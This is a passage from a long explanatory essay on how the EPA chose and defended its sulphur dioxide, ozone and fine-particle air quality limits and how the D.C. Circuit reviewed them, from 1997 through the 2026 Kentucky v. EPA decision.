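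This seems stricter than his 2002 opinion, which excused EPA from stating how much risk it would accept. The evidence probably explains the difference. In 1997, EPA was unsure how much harm fine particles did below 15 µg/m³, whereas in 1996 it had already agreed that sulphur dioxide was affecting thousands of people and that repeated effects mattered.

Tatel sent the decision back without ordering a new limit. According to the D.C. Circuit in a later case, EPA did not begin the review that responded to his ruling until May 2006. EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Dioxide* (2010) set a limit of 75 ppb averaged over one hour, twelve years after the ruling. This still allows some short bursts, because five minutes at 0.60 ppm (600 ppb) in an otherwise clean hour averages only 50 ppb. Industry challenged the new limit and lost. The Environmental Defense Fund, which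 had helped bring the 1998 case, said in *Court decision leaves EPA air safeguard in place* that the limit would prevent more than 50,000 asthma attacks a year.

### The 15-microgram limit returns to court

In 2006 EPA lowered the daily limit for fine particles from 65 to 35 µg/m³ but kept the annual limit at 15. Its science advisory committee, CASAC, had recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14. States and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit found in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009) that EPA had not adequately explained why 15 was low enough.

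One fault was that EPA ignored evidence about short-term exposure when it set the annual limit, and left short-term risks to the daily one. Researchers had found that people in Phoenix, in Santa Clara County in California and in eight Canadian cities became ill after brief exposures even where the annual average was below 15. EPA did not dispute these findings.

A city whose air contained 14 µg/m³ of fine particles every day of the year would meet both the annual limit and the daily limit of 35, so neither would make its air cleaner. CASAC had warned EPA about places somewhat like this, with fairly high annual averages and few extreme days.

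EPA predicted that states would also lower pollution on ordinary days when they reduced the peaks. Peak and ordinary levels had fallen together in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But EPA's own consultants had attributed that fall to controls on larger particles and other pollutants, and EPA did not explain why controls aimed at peaks of fine particles would have the same effect. A city that already met the daily limit would not have to do anything. EPA had also said in 1997 that an annual limit was the more reliable way to reduce both short-term and long-term risks, and it did not adequately explain why it had changed its view.

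The other fault was in how EPA treated evidence about children. A study in Southern California had followed children over time and found that their lungs grew more slowly where there were more fine particles, even below 15 µg/m³. EPA's staff thought the study, if given much weight, supported a limit of 13 µg/m³. EPA set it aside because it was the only one of its kind and covered one region. An earlier study of 24 cities had also linked particles to weaker lungs in children, but EPA discounted the similarity because its researchers had measured each child only once.

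The judges thought EPA had overstated the importance of this difference. In its own scientific review, EPA had treated the two studies as related and described the evidence of lasting harm to children as "fairly strong". EPA had relied mainly on studies of deaths among adults. Those studies provide little information about illness in children, who breathe in more pollution for their weight. EPA also failed to explain in the final rule how the limit would protect old people or those with heart and lung disease, although it had earlier identified both groups as at greater risk.

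The judges left the limit of 15 in force while EPA reconsidered it, because EPA might be able to fix its explanation and because cancelling a limit for being too weak would remove the protection it did provide. EPA had lowered the annual limit to 12 by the time of its 2020 review.

### What EPA was allowed to ignore

The challengers' strongest evidence in 2009 seems to have been an estimate by EPA's consultants that 3,700 people in nine cities would die early under the agency's standards, and that an annual limit of 12 might reduce the number by 80%. EPA refused to use these figures because nobody knew whether there was a threshold below which particles were harmless. The judges deferred to EPA, as they had on a similar assessment in 2002.

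EPA's objection was weaker than it sounds, because the estimate of 3,700 deaths already assumed that particles did no harm below 7.5 µg/m³. The estimate would have been badly misleading only if the true threshold was well above that level. EPA could disregard this estimate, even though the deaths its limit would allow were what was at stake, but not a study of children's lungs in Southern California.

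The judges also accepted EPA's use of the average pollution levels in the two main studies of long-term exposure, 17.7 and 18 µg/m³. The challengers pointed out that both studies had found harm in years when the average was below 15. EPA's staff and the researchers answered that people might still be suffering from dirtier air they had breathed earlier. The court thought a limit somewhat below the two averages was a reasonable response.

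In the same decision, the judges were much stricter about haze. EPA had set its secondary standard for fine particles, which protects visibility, at the same level as the primary one. Its staff had proposed a target visibility of 40 to 60 kilometres, because most people who looked at photographs and simulated views had called that acceptable. EPA rejected this as too subjective and named no target of its own. The judges held that failing to name a target broke the law, because the Act requires EPA to "specify a level of air quality" that protects public welfare.

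EPA must decide how much haze is acceptable, but it does not have to say how many deaths are acceptable. The judges relied on the wording of the section on secondary standards, although the section on primary standards has much the same structure and also uses the word "requisite". The photographs were also a modest version of Breyer's idea of measuring what the public will tolerate. Tolerance is easier to measure for haze than for a risk of death because people can see the haze they are judging.

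### Does explaining change the number?

A duty to give reasons might affect only how EPA writes its rules. In both cases, the judges said EPA could keep its decision if it found a better explanation. EPA has done this with the coarser particles that come from construction, farming and mining.

In 1999 the D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's use of PM10 to control coarse particles. PM10 includes fine particles, so a PM10 limit allows fewer coarse particles where there are more fine ones, and EPA had offered little justification beyond convenience. In 2006 EPA kept PM10 and the old daily limit of 150 µg/m³, but now defended this effect. It argued that cities have more fine particles than the countryside, so the limit allows fewer coarse particles in cities, where the evidence of harm is strongest. The court accepted this argument in 2009.

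The sulphur dioxide and fine-particle limits became stricter after the court sent them back. Two cases are not much evidence, and years of new research and changes of government came between the rulings and the new limits, but the rulings could plausibly have helped. To keep the fine-particle limit at 15, EPA would have had to answer the studies from Phoenix, Santa Clara and Canada honestly, and there may have been no good answer. A duty to explain can rule out a number when every available explanation conflicts with the evidence. Among the numbers that remain, the duty mostly affects what EPA writes about its choice.

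When an Administrator gives a reason for one limit, it also becomes harder for a successor to reason differently about the next. In 2009, the judges used EPA's statements from 1997 against it. A successor may still change course, but has to acknowledge the change and explain it.

McGarity (2015), a law professor at the University of Texas, concluded that EPA's traditional approach is "neither incoherent nor irrational" and adapts easily to pollutants without a threshold. The court's decisions support him to the extent that EPA can reason carefully about studies, sensitive groups and expert advice without a known safe level, but they do not provide the cut-off that Williams asked for.

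### Strict limits and lax ones

Industry has had a harder task in court than challengers seeking stricter limits, although the court's stated rule is to defer to EPA equally whether a limit is challenged as too strict or too lax. Between 1980 and 2009, the judges rejected industry's complaints that limits on lead, ozone and particles were stricter than the evidence justified, except in a constitutional ruling that the Supreme Court reversed. When industry won on other grounds in 1999, the court faulted what EPA had measured or failed to consider, such as the ultraviolet light that ozone blocks.

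In the 2009 case, farming groups argued that rural dust was harmless, citing studies of dust storms and of volcanic ash from Mount St. Helens. The judges replied that the groups had treated uncertainty about the danger as proof of safety. In the same decision, they allowed EPA to limit rural dust on "inconclusive" evidence but found that it had dismissed the evidence about children's lungs too quickly.

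This follows fairly naturally from the Act. The margin of safety is meant to cover uncertain harms, so uncertainty is a better reason for a stricter limit than for a weaker one. Tatel had noted in 1998 that the court's cases let EPA guard against unknown dangers, but he left open whether they also let it refuse a margin against documented ones.

EPA has nevertheless won cases by citing uncertainty to defend weaker limits, as it did over the daily limit in 2002 and the estimate of 3,700 deaths in 2009. It lost when it had already agreed that repeated asthma attacks mattered, and when it had not disputed CASAC's account of the short-term studies. An Administrator who wants a weak limit therefore has a better chance in court by questioning the evidence than by accepting it and calling the harm tolerable. This incentive is perverse because Williams and Tatel had both asked EPA, in different ways,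 to say openly what harm it considers tolerable.

Some lawyers explained the 2009 result differently. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *DC Circuit Remands USEPA’s 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS*, described the court as willing to "second guess" EPA on highly technical issues despite a supposedly deferential test. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, called it remarkable that the Bush administration's air pollution rules had fared so badly, even before a relatively conservative court. Poor work by the Bush administration could explain some of the pattern, but not the sulphur dioxide decision, which the Clinton administration made.

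Delay offsets much of whatever advantage environmental groups have in argument. When judges find a limit too weak, they usually leave it in place, and people go on breathing the same air while EPA reconsiders, as the asthma patients did for twelve years. Other challenges go undecided. In 2020 EPA kept the annual fine-particle limit at 12 and several groups sued, but more than five years later the court had still not ruled on whether that limit was too weak.

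## How were the ozone limits of 0.075 and 0.070 ppm chosen and defended?

In 1997 EPA set the ozone limit no lower than 0.08 ppm, partly because nobody had tested volunteers at lower concentrations. Researchers soon did, and EPA lowered the limit to 0.075 ppm in 2008 and to 0.070 ppm in 2015. The first cut was larger than it looks because EPA rounded readings under the old limit to two decimal places, so an area could record 0.084 ppm and still comply.

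### Breathing ozone for 6.6 hours

In the experiments behind both limits, healthy young adults exercised moderately for most of 6.6 hours while breathing a known concentration of ozone. Before and after, researchers measured how much air the participants exhaled in the first second of blowing out as hard as they could. The researchers then compared the change with the change after breathing filtered air.

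William Adams published two of these studies, in 2002 and 2006, each with thirty volunteers. He tested 0.06 and 0.08 ppm but nothing in between. In 2009 a team led by Schelegle tested volunteers at 0.072 ppm.

EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2015) summarizes the results. At 0.060 ppm, volunteers in four studies lost 2.7% of their lung function on average, and about 10% of them lost more than a tenth. At 0.072 ppm, the average loss was about 6%, and they also had significantly more respiratory symptoms. At 0.080 ppm, about 25% of volunteers lost more than a tenth of their lung function. EPA saw the loss increase smoothly between 0.040 and 0.120 ppm, with no sign of a threshold.

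Individual responses vary widely around the averages. Someone who reacts strongly to ozone tends to do so again months later, so the 10% who did so at 0.060 ppm were probably more sensitive than the rest and not reacting by chance. Ozone may also harm their airways in ways that a breathing test misses. At 0.060 ppm, the lowest concentration at which anyone had looked for inflammation, white blood cells moved into the volunteers' airways, a sign of injury.

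### Two people out of thirty

When EPA chose 0.075 ppm in 2008, it had only two studies of ozone exposure below 0.080 ppm, both by Adams. Adams found no statistically significant loss of lung function at 0.060 ppm in his 2006 study, but EPA reanalysed his data and concluded that the loss was statistically significant.

EPA explained in the Federal Register (2008) that it had asked a different question from Adams, who had looked for hour-by-hour differences between several patterns of exposure, using a test that some CASAC members thought very conservative. EPA compared lung function only before and after the full 6.6 hours. Industry groups objected that nobody had peer-reviewed this reanalysis, and that the average loss, under 3%, was within the 3% to 5% by which one person's readings normally vary. But this variation goes in both directions, and much of it cancels out in an average of thirty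 people, so a small average loss can still be real.

Two of the thirty volunteers (7%) lost at least 10% of their lung function at 0.060 ppm, though other ways of measuring gave as many as six. Industry called two people a "woefully inadequate" basis for a national limit. Health groups pointed out that 7% of the American population was 21 million people. EPA considered the large losses in individual volunteers the study's most important finding for public health, but refused to apply the 7% figure to the whole country.

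EPA was right to be cautious about the percentage, because two people out of thirty is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 22%, even among healthy young adults. But the later estimate of 10% suggests that Adams's small sample had not exaggerated the problem.

### From healthy adults to children with asthma

A standard has to protect sensitive people, and Adams had tested only healthy ones. EPA reasoned that losing a tenth of lung function might not harm a healthy adult but should count as an adverse effect in someone with asthma, who has less lung capacity in reserve. EPA also had evidence that people with asthma react more strongly to ozone. Experiments at higher concentrations had mostly found more inflammation in their airways, and studies of asthmatic children outside the laboratory had found larger losses of lung function.

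If 0.080 ppm clearly affected healthy adults, some people with asthma would probably react at a lower concentration. No experiment showed how much lower. EPA used 0.070 as a rough marker and estimated how many asthmatic schoolchildren in twelve cities would breathe at least that much over eight hours while active:

| Pollution data | Limit of 0.075 ppm | Limit of 0.070 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 5% of asthmatic children | About 2% |
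| 2004 | 0.6% | None |

EPA concluded that the difference between 5% and 2% was not "appreciable" from a public health perspective because the estimates were so uncertain. Among 100,000 asthmatic children, the difference would be 3,000 children. If the model was wrong about how hard children breathe or how long they play outside, both estimates would probably be off in the same direction, so the comparison between the two limits should be more reliable than either estimate alone.

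### Why EPA stopped at 0.075

CASAC's ozone panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm. Stephen Johnson, then the Administrator, proposed a range of 0.070 to 0.075 ppm and set the limit at 0.075.

Johnson wanted a limit "appreciably below" 0.080 ppm, where the evidence of harm to healthy people was strong. He thought a limit under 0.075 ppm would bring significant further benefits only if health risks continued well below the concentrations in the main experiments, and if ozone itself was causing the illnesses that population studies had found at those lower levels. He was "not prepared to make these assumptions".

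This is a demanding test for a law that requires a margin against unproven harm, and it fits poorly with other parts of the same decision. EPA agreed with an outside report that Adams's results were consistent with a response that did not "end abruptly" below 0.08 ppm. EPA's own risk estimates fell as the limit became stricter, with no clear breakpoint. Adams had tested no concentrations between 0.06 and 0.08 ppm, so no experiment of this kind distinguished 0.075 from 0.070.

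Johnson's successor reconsidered the 0.075 ppm limit. In January 2010 EPA proposed a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm in a notice also called *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone*, but it withdrew the proposal in September 2011 after the White House intervened. The lawsuits over the 0.075 ppm limit then went ahead.

### Science or policy?

In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld the 0.075 ppm limit against some challengers who called it too strict and others who called it too weak. Mississippi and several industry groups argued that if 0.08 ppm had been exactly strict enough in 1997, EPA had to show what had changed since. The judges replied that this argument assumed only one limit could be "requisite" at any time, which would require a scientific certainty that nobody had. They said EPA could revise a limit because the evidence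 had changed or because its earlier judgment had been wrong.

The D.C. Circuit treats the question of which limit is "requisite" as a judgment on which reasonable officials can differ, although the Supreme Court's definition of the word seems to describe a single number.

Environmental groups and another group of states argued that 0.075 ppm left too small a margin below 0.080. The judges said they had rarely found that a standard lacked a margin of safety, and had never done so because of their own view of how wide the margin should be. They found that EPA had considered people with asthma, children and the elderly. The challengers had given them no reason to doubt that 0.075 was "appreciably below" 0.080, although it was only 6% lower.

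The judges examined EPA's departure from CASAC's advice more closely. They distinguished the committee's scientific findings from its policy recommendations. If CASAC concludes that a certain concentration is likely to harm people, EPA must either give a scientific reason for disagreeing or accept the finding and explain why it considers the harm too mild to count as adverse. But if CASAC merely thinks a lower limit would provide a better margin of safety, it is making the same kind of policy judgment as the Administrator, and the Administrator's judgment prevails.

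CASAC had written that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070 ppm, but had not made clear whether it expected people to be harmed at 0.070 or simply wanted more protection. The D.C. Circuit resolved this doubt in EPA's favour. The judges added that if CASAC had found that harm was likely at 0.070, EPA's general remarks about growing uncertainty below 0.075 would have been "unacceptable".

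The distinction fits Oren's point about the 1997 limits, that deciding whom to protect is an ethical choice, but it is hard to apply to a pollutant without a threshold. Advice to set the limit no higher than 0.070 ppm depends on judgments about how much harm occurs at that level and how much is acceptable, and scientists may not separate the two unless asked.

### A new experiment and a new definition of harm

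In 2015 EPA lowered the limit to 0.070 ppm. The Administrator, Gina McCarthy, relied heavily on experiments with volunteers, including the Schelegle study. She noted that 0.070 was well below 0.080 and below 0.072, the lowest concentration known to cause both reduced lung function and more symptoms. The new limit would prevent nearly all repeated exposures to those concentrations and protect most people from repeated exposure to 0.060. She also expected fewer hospital admissions and deaths.

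The figure of 0.072 ppm mattered because EPA had changed its definition of harm. In 2008 it had said that losing a tenth of lung function should count as adverse in sensitive people, and some volunteers had lost that much at 0.060 ppm. In 2015 it followed American Thoracic Society guidelines, under which a temporary loss is adverse if it comes with symptoms. Volunteers at 0.060 ppm had not shown a clear increase in symptoms, so 0.072 ppm became the lowest concentration with a definite adverse effect.

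EPA gave two reasons for the change. The evidence did not show whether a brief loss of lung function, without symptoms, raised people's risk of more serious illness. And CASAC had said only that the losses seen at 0.060 ppm "could be adverse" in people with lung disease.

Those are fair reasons for doubt, but healthy volunteers were the wrong people to check for symptoms. In the same notice, EPA described studies in which asthmatic children had both symptoms and reduced lung function when ozone rose, while children in general had only reduced lung function. The absence of symptoms in healthy adults at 0.060 ppm is therefore little reassurance about children with asthma.

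EPA had a better argument in its estimates of what people breathe. Under a limit of 0.070 ppm, most days are cleaner than the limit and children spend much of their time resting or indoors, so they do not exercise for hours in 0.070 ppm every day. EPA estimated that under this limit, 96% to more than 99% of children in the cities it studied would be exposed to 0.060 ppm or above at most once while active.

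The estimates included the days above the limit that the rule allows. An area complies if its fourth-highest daily reading each year, averaged over three years, is no higher than 0.070 ppm, so about three days a year can exceed it. EPA focused on children with at least two exposures because inflammation from a single exposure can heal completely, while repeated inflammation can become chronic. That is a medical reason for ignoring single exposures, but ignoring them also makes the remaining risk look smaller.

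CASAC labeled its advice more carefully this time. It found scientific support for a range of 0.060 to 0.070 ppm and called the choice within that range a policy judgment. It then urged EPA, as "policy advice", to go below 0.070 ppm, warning that a limit of 0.070 might not provide the adequate margin of safety the law requires.

### Ozone from wildfires and other countries

The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit of 0.070 ppm in *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019). Industry groups argued that EPA should have considered its "adverse economic, social, and energy impacts", including lost jobs and higher energy prices. The judges answered that these were costs, which EPA could not consider under *Whitman*.

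Industry and several states also argued that background ozone made the new limit impossible to meet in some places, and that Congress could not have wanted an unattainable standard. EPA defines background ozone as ozone that would exist without any human emissions in the United States. Some of it is natural, for example from wildfires, and some forms from the emissions of foreign factories.

The judges pointed out that, under this argument, if background ozone anywhere in the country exceeded the level needed to protect health, EPA would have to set the national limit at that higher, unhealthy level. People in places that could easily have cleaner air would then lose protection because of conditions elsewhere.

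Congress had instead dealt with background ozone by excusing some areas when EPA enforces a standard. A state may be able to discount readings caused by a wildfire or another exceptional event. It may also get its plan approved if pollution from abroad is all that keeps it from meeting the limit, and a similar exception covers some rural areas that receive ozone from elsewhere. The states replied that these exceptions were hard to obtain. The judges held that even if this was true, Congress had chosen to address background ozone at the enforcement stage.

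The states also made a constitutional argument about background ozone, saying that EPA had ignored the principle Congress gave it. The judges replied that *Whitman* had found an intelligible principle in the Act, and that EPA could not remove it by misreading the statute.

The judges also wrote that the Act "prohibits EPA from adjusting for background ozone" when it sets a standard. That reading largely excludes the rule Williams suggested in 1999, which would have barred limits that natural ozone alone would exceed.

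### Too little margin?

Environmental groups challenged 0.070 as too weak. They cited data suggesting that 18,000 children would have repeated exposures to at least 0.070 ppm while active, in the worst year and place that EPA had studied. The D.C. Circuit replied that a standard for a non-threshold pollutant does not have to eliminate all risk, and it did not ask EPA why 18,000 was an acceptable number.

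The groups also relied on CASAC's statement that there was "substantial scientific certainty of a variety of adverse effects" at 0.070 ppm. This looks very much like the finding that the judges had said was missing in 2013, which would have required EPA to give a scientific answer. But the 2019 judges treated the statement as a reason for CASAC's policy advice. Because CASAC had included 0.070 ppm in the range it said the science supported, the judges concluded that EPA had followed the scientific recommendation and rejected only the policy one.

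This reading follows CASAC's own labels, but it gives the stronger half of the 2013 ruling little effect. EPA could have offered a scientific answer, perhaps that the nearest experiment with clear symptoms was at 0.072 ppm, but it only had to say that 0.070 would still provide substantial protection. If a committee wants its doubts about a number to bind EPA, it would do better to leave that number out of its recommended range.

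Finally, the groups objected that EPA had abandoned its 2008 definition of an adverse effect. The judges held that each review starts afresh and that EPA had explained the change. The ruling gives the agency considerable freedom, because changing the definition also changes the concentration from which the margin of safety is measured. Under the 2008 definition, the new limit would have been above a concentration that harmed sensitive people.

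EPA did lose on the secondary standard, which protects plants. CASAC had found that EPA could allow no more than a particular seasonal exposure to ozone if it wanted to reduce visible damage to leaves. EPA replied that the evidence was too uncertain to choose any level, and the judges sent the standard back to the agency. A definite scientific finding about leaves thus constrained EPA more than CASAC's advice about the margin for children did.

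### How wide were the margins?

Each of the three recent limits can be compared with the lowest concentration at which EPA was confident, at the time, that volunteers had suffered an adverse effect:

| Year | Limit (ppm) | Lowest clearly harmful concentration (ppm) | Limit compared with that concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.08 (0.084 after rounding) | 0.080 | Equal, or 5% higher after rounding |
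| 2008 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 6% lower |
| 2015 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 3% lower |

The margin is tiny by this measure. A toxicologist would divide 0.080 ppm by ten just to allow for differences among people, giving a limit of 0.008 ppm. Nobody could meet that limit, because peak natural ozone was several times higher even at the cleanest site Tatel listed in 1999.

EPA meant something different by "margin" in each of the two later decisions. In 2008 it mainly meant a gap below 0.080 ppm to cover the difference between healthy volunteers and people with asthma. By 2015 almost no gap remained, and EPA relied mostly on its expectation that few children would repeatedly breathe harmful concentrations while active. This margin depends on how people spend their time as well as on air quality.

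Both decisions used as a reference point an ozone concentration close to the limit that was known to cause harm, not one known to be safe. That concentration fell from 0.080 to 0.072 ppm after a research team tested people at the lower level. In the 2015 rule, EPA noted the need for more research on healthy people and people with asthma at concentrations between 0.040 and 0.070 ppm.

EPA kept the limit at 0.070 ppm in its *Review of the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards*, published on December 31, 2020. Under the Act's five-year cycle, the next review was due by the end of 2025.

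## How did the fine-particle limit fall from 15 to 9 micrograms, and what did the court accept?

EPA could compare its ozone limits with concentrations that had harmed volunteers in a laboratory. Such experiments can't test whether years of exposure to fine particles shorten lives, so for long-term exposure EPA has relied on cohort studies and the average pollution levels they report. Using those averages, it lowered the annual limit from 15 µg/m³, set in 1997, to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

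### How to get a limit from study averages

The method has four steps:

1. List the key studies that found a statistically significant link between long-term exposure and death or serious illness.
2. Look up each study's mean, the average pollution level over the people and years it covered.
3. Find the lowest of these means.
4. Set the limit somewhat below it.

If four studies had means of 11, 13, 14 and 17 µg/m³, EPA might set the limit at 10 or 10.5, below the lowest mean. The method does not specify how far below.

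EPA looks at the mean because most of a study's data usually lie near it, so researchers know the death rate there more precisely than elsewhere. For a simple straight line fitted to the data:

uncertainty at a given level = uncertainty at the mean × √(1 + d²)

Here d is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's exposures are spread. In an invented study with a mean exposure of 10 µg/m³ and a standard deviation of 3, the estimated death rate is 1.4 times as uncertain at 7 µg/m³ as at 10, and 2.2 times as uncertain at 4. Real cohort studies use more complicated models, but they also have less data at levels that few people breathed.

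The uncertainty grows gradually and equally in both directions from the mean, so in the invented study, researchers know no more about 13 µg/m³ than about 7. The mean is also not a threshold. Researchers find a link only because people who breathed less pollution died less often, and many of those people breathed less than the mean. A study with a mean of 10 therefore contains some evidence that air at 8 is healthier than air at 10.

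The mean also depends on who is in the study. If half the people live in towns at 5 µg/m³ and half in cities at 15, the mean is 10, a level that nobody breathed. Researchers could be confident about the death rate at 10 only by assuming that the death rate changes in a straight line between 5 and 15.

### From 15 to 12

In 1997 the lowest average level among the studies EPA relied on was about 16 µg/m³, and EPA chose a limit of 15. It kept that limit in 2006, and judges sent the decision back in 2009. By 2012 EPA had newer studies that found significant harm at average levels between 12.8 and 14.8 µg/m³. That December it chose 12, just below the lowest of these. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, EPA went no lower because of remaining uncertainties in the evidence.

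The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, challenged the limit of 12 micrograms and lost in *National Association of Manufacturers v. EPA* (2014). The court accepted a limit somewhat below the lowest average at which key studies had found harm. It also found it reasonable for EPA to consider people near busy roads, who may breathe dirtier air than the rest of their city. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit relied on both parts of that decision.

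### The average of the means, or the lowest?

EPA reviewed the limit again in 2020, when Andrew Wheeler was Administrator under President Trump. CASAC could not agree on whether to change it. Some members thought the link between fine particles and deaths was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places with average levels below 12 µg/m³, and to studies that still found harm after excluding exposures above 12 µg/m³.

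Wheeler kept the limit at 12 µg/m³. He was wary of comparing study means directly with the limit and of putting too much weight on these studies. He averaged the means of the American studies that relied on ground monitors, rather than taking the lowest mean, and got 13.5 µg/m³, which was above the existing limit.

Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA Administrator, again used the lowest mean. One newer study had a mean of 9.3 µg/m³, and in March 2024 EPA published a limit of 9.

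The same evidence can support very different limits, depending on whether an official sets the limit just below the average of the studies' means or just below the lowest one. Suppose five studies have means of 9, 12, 13, 15 and 18 µg/m³. The average is 13.4 and the lowest is 9, so one official could defend a limit of 13 and another a limit of 8.5.

Wheeler's average seems the worse guide for a law that requires a margin of safety. In the invented example, a limit of 13 would permit the pollution levels at which three of the five studies found harm. A sixth study, from a place with a mean of 20, would raise the average to 14.5, although finding harm at 20 is no reason to think that 14 is safe. Adding a study cannot raise the lowest mean. But a single study determines that mean, so a serious error in that study could lead EPA to set the wrong limit.

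### Had the science changed?

Regan cited new research and also interpreted the older research differently. Some of the newer studies adjusted more thoroughly for other risks. Others, called accountability studies, examined whether people's health improved after a policy or event reduced pollution. He also gave weight to studies that used hybrid models, which combine monitor readings with satellite data and other information. Wheeler's average had left those studies out. These models let researchers include rural residents, which tends to lower a study's mean pollution level.

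The Kentucky Attorney General argues in the petition that the more obvious change since 2020 was "political, not scientific". EPA considered only two new studies based on ground monitors, and only one of them had a mean below 12 µg/m³. EPA also acknowledged many of the same uncertainties as in 2020 but decided "to place less weight" on them.

The states also accused EPA of using the limit to promote environmental justice and fight climate change. The judges found nothing in the record to support this. They noted that CASAC had also recommended a lower limit, and that the states did not accuse the committee of improper motives.

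This time CASAC had agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. The unanimity is less impressive because most of its members were new since the previous review. But one of the two members who served both times had supported a limit of 12 in the earlier review and now considered it inadequate.

Both sides are partly right. The study with a mean of 9.3 µg/m³ was new, and anyone who used the lowest mean could no longer defend a limit of 12 µg/m³. But no study could show that Regan should use the lowest mean rather than the average.

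### The case for 10

A majority of CASAC's members recommended lowering the limit to 8–10 µg/m³, while a minority recommended 10–11. Ten was the only figure in both ranges, and industry groups argued that EPA's own reasoning supported it.

Their argument relied on the way EPA enforces the limit. An area complies only if its dirtiest monitor does, so its residents on average breathe cleaner air than the limit allows. EPA had written that a limit up to 15% to 18% above a study's mean would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For the study with the lowest mean, that gives:

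9.3 × 1.15 ≈ 10.7 µg/m³

9.3 × 1.18 ≈ 11.0 µg/m³

Dividing by the same percentages shows roughly what the average resident would breathe in an area that just met each limit:

| Limit (µg/m³) | Approximate average exposure (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 10.2–10.4 |
| 10 | 8.5–8.7 |
| 9 | 7.6–7.8 |

A limit of 12 would allow average exposure above 9.3, but a limit of 10 would not. The industry groups therefore had a good argument that 10 was low enough to protect the average resident.

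EPA replied that it also wanted to protect people where pollution is highest. Under a limit of 10 µg/m³, someone living beside the dirtiest monitor could breathe air above the lowest study mean of 9.3. A limit below 9.3 keeps that person's exposure below the mean too. The judges accepted this answer, citing the 2014 decision about people near busy roads.

It is a persuasive reason for rejecting 10, since a standard that protects people only on average would leave out those who most need protection. But it does not justify 9 in particular, because 9.2 and 8 are also below 9.3, and CASAC's majority had been willing to accept 8. The judges observed that 9 was near the middle of the majority's range. They did not have to consider why EPA had not gone lower, because every challenger wanted a weaker limit.

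The industry groups also said EPA had exaggerated the benefits by comparing the new limit with a hypothetical scenario in which no area's air was cleaner than 12 µg/m³. Most areas already had cleaner air than that. The judges allowed the comparison because, without a new limit, an area's air could later worsen until it just met the old one.

### EPA changes sides

By the time the judges ruled, EPA wanted them to cancel the limit. The agency had defended it in a 2024 brief, arguing that it could revise a standard between five-year reviews without completing a "thorough review" of the science, and that it had been right to ignore cost. The judges heard argument in December 2024. In February 2025 the agency, now under President Trump's new Administrator, asked them to pause the case, and it later said it intended to write a replacement rule.

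In November 2025 EPA abandoned that plan and asked the court to cancel the limit. It now argued that it had lacked authority to revise the standard without a thorough review and that it should have considered cost. E&E News' *EPA to scrap lifesaving soot pollution limit* quotes the agency's complaint about "extraordinary" compliance costs.

If the judges had agreed, EPA could have gone back to 12 µg/m³ without proposing a rule, inviting comments or explaining why 12 was protective enough. Vargas describes the motion as one of several in which the Trump administration asked courts to cancel its predecessor's policies. The request was ironic, because EPA used the same filing, quoted in Newsday, to criticise its former leaders for acting "without the rigorous, stepwise process that Congress required".

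The Supreme Court had recently made this kind of reversal harder by holding, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. A law professor called EPA's motion a "Hail Mary pass," and the E&E News article of that title reports that *Loper Bright* could make the motion even less likely to succeed.

On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the limit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA*. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote the opinion. In 1999 he had joined Williams in holding that EPA had no principle for deciding how strict to make its limits.

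The judges relied on the wording of the Act to decide whether every revision needs a thorough review. One sentence requires EPA to complete a thorough review every five years. The next lets EPA act "earlier or more frequently" and omits the word "thorough". Since 1970 the Act has also allowed EPA to revise a standard in the same manner as it sets one. The judges reasoned that requiring a full review every time would stop EPA from responding quickly to new research.

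*Loper Bright* left the judges much less freedom over the number than over the meaning of the Act. The Supreme Court had said that courts must respect Congress's choice when it lawfully gives a decision to an agency, and Section 109 leaves the level of a standard to the Administrator's judgment. The court therefore still gave a good deal of deference to the number EPA had chosen in 2024, though it gave none to the agency's new reading of the Act.

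The ruling may also help an Administrator who wants a weaker limit. A lawyer at the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the present EPA, too, can revise a standard early without a thorough review. It would still have to justify the new number. Returning to 12 would be difficult after CASAC's unanimous advice, but 10 was within both ranges its members recommended.

### Cost by another route

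Under *Whitman*, EPA may not consider cost when it sets a standard, but the challengers argued that it must weigh cost when deciding whether to revise one. They relied on the Act's instruction to revise standards "as may be appropriate" and on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the words "appropriate and necessary" in another part of the Act required EPA to consider cost. Justice Scalia wrote in that case that it was hardly rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars' worth of benefits.

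The judges answered that Scalia had also written *Whitman*, and that in *Michigan* he had distinguished the two cases. Section 109 expressly makes public health the test for a standard. The Act says that revisions must be appropriate "in accordance with" that test, so "appropriate" does not add a separate test. The judges added that considering cost would have the same forbidden effect whether EPA was deciding to revise a limit or setting a new one. If EPA declined to reconsider a limit of 12 micrograms because a limit of 9 would be too expensive, cost would have determined the limit.

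The states also argued that cost could help guide EPA's decisions on "nonthreshold" pollutants, because *Whitman* had accepted that EPA must make "judgments of degree" about them. They quoted Justice Breyer, who had written that the Act does not require EPA to eliminate every health risk "at any economic cost". The judges replied that *Whitman*'s main opinion unambiguously ruled out considering cost, and that Breyer had agreed.

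That settles the matter for a lower court, but the states had identified a real gap, since an Administrator who knows only that a pollutant causes harm cannot tell how low to set the limit. In 2024 EPA used the lowest mean concentration in the studies to decide, and the judges did not have to say what else it could use.

The Kentucky Attorney General's petition to the Supreme Court bases a constitutional objection on this gap. EPA says it does not have to eliminate all risk, but it also refuses to consider cost. The petition argues that a future Administrator could therefore choose a limit with no risk at all, whatever the consequences. This overstates the danger, because no study has a mean near zero and EPA would have to explain why so strict a limit was "requisite". But the warning has some force because, as the petition points out, the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tighter primary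 standard as arbitrary.

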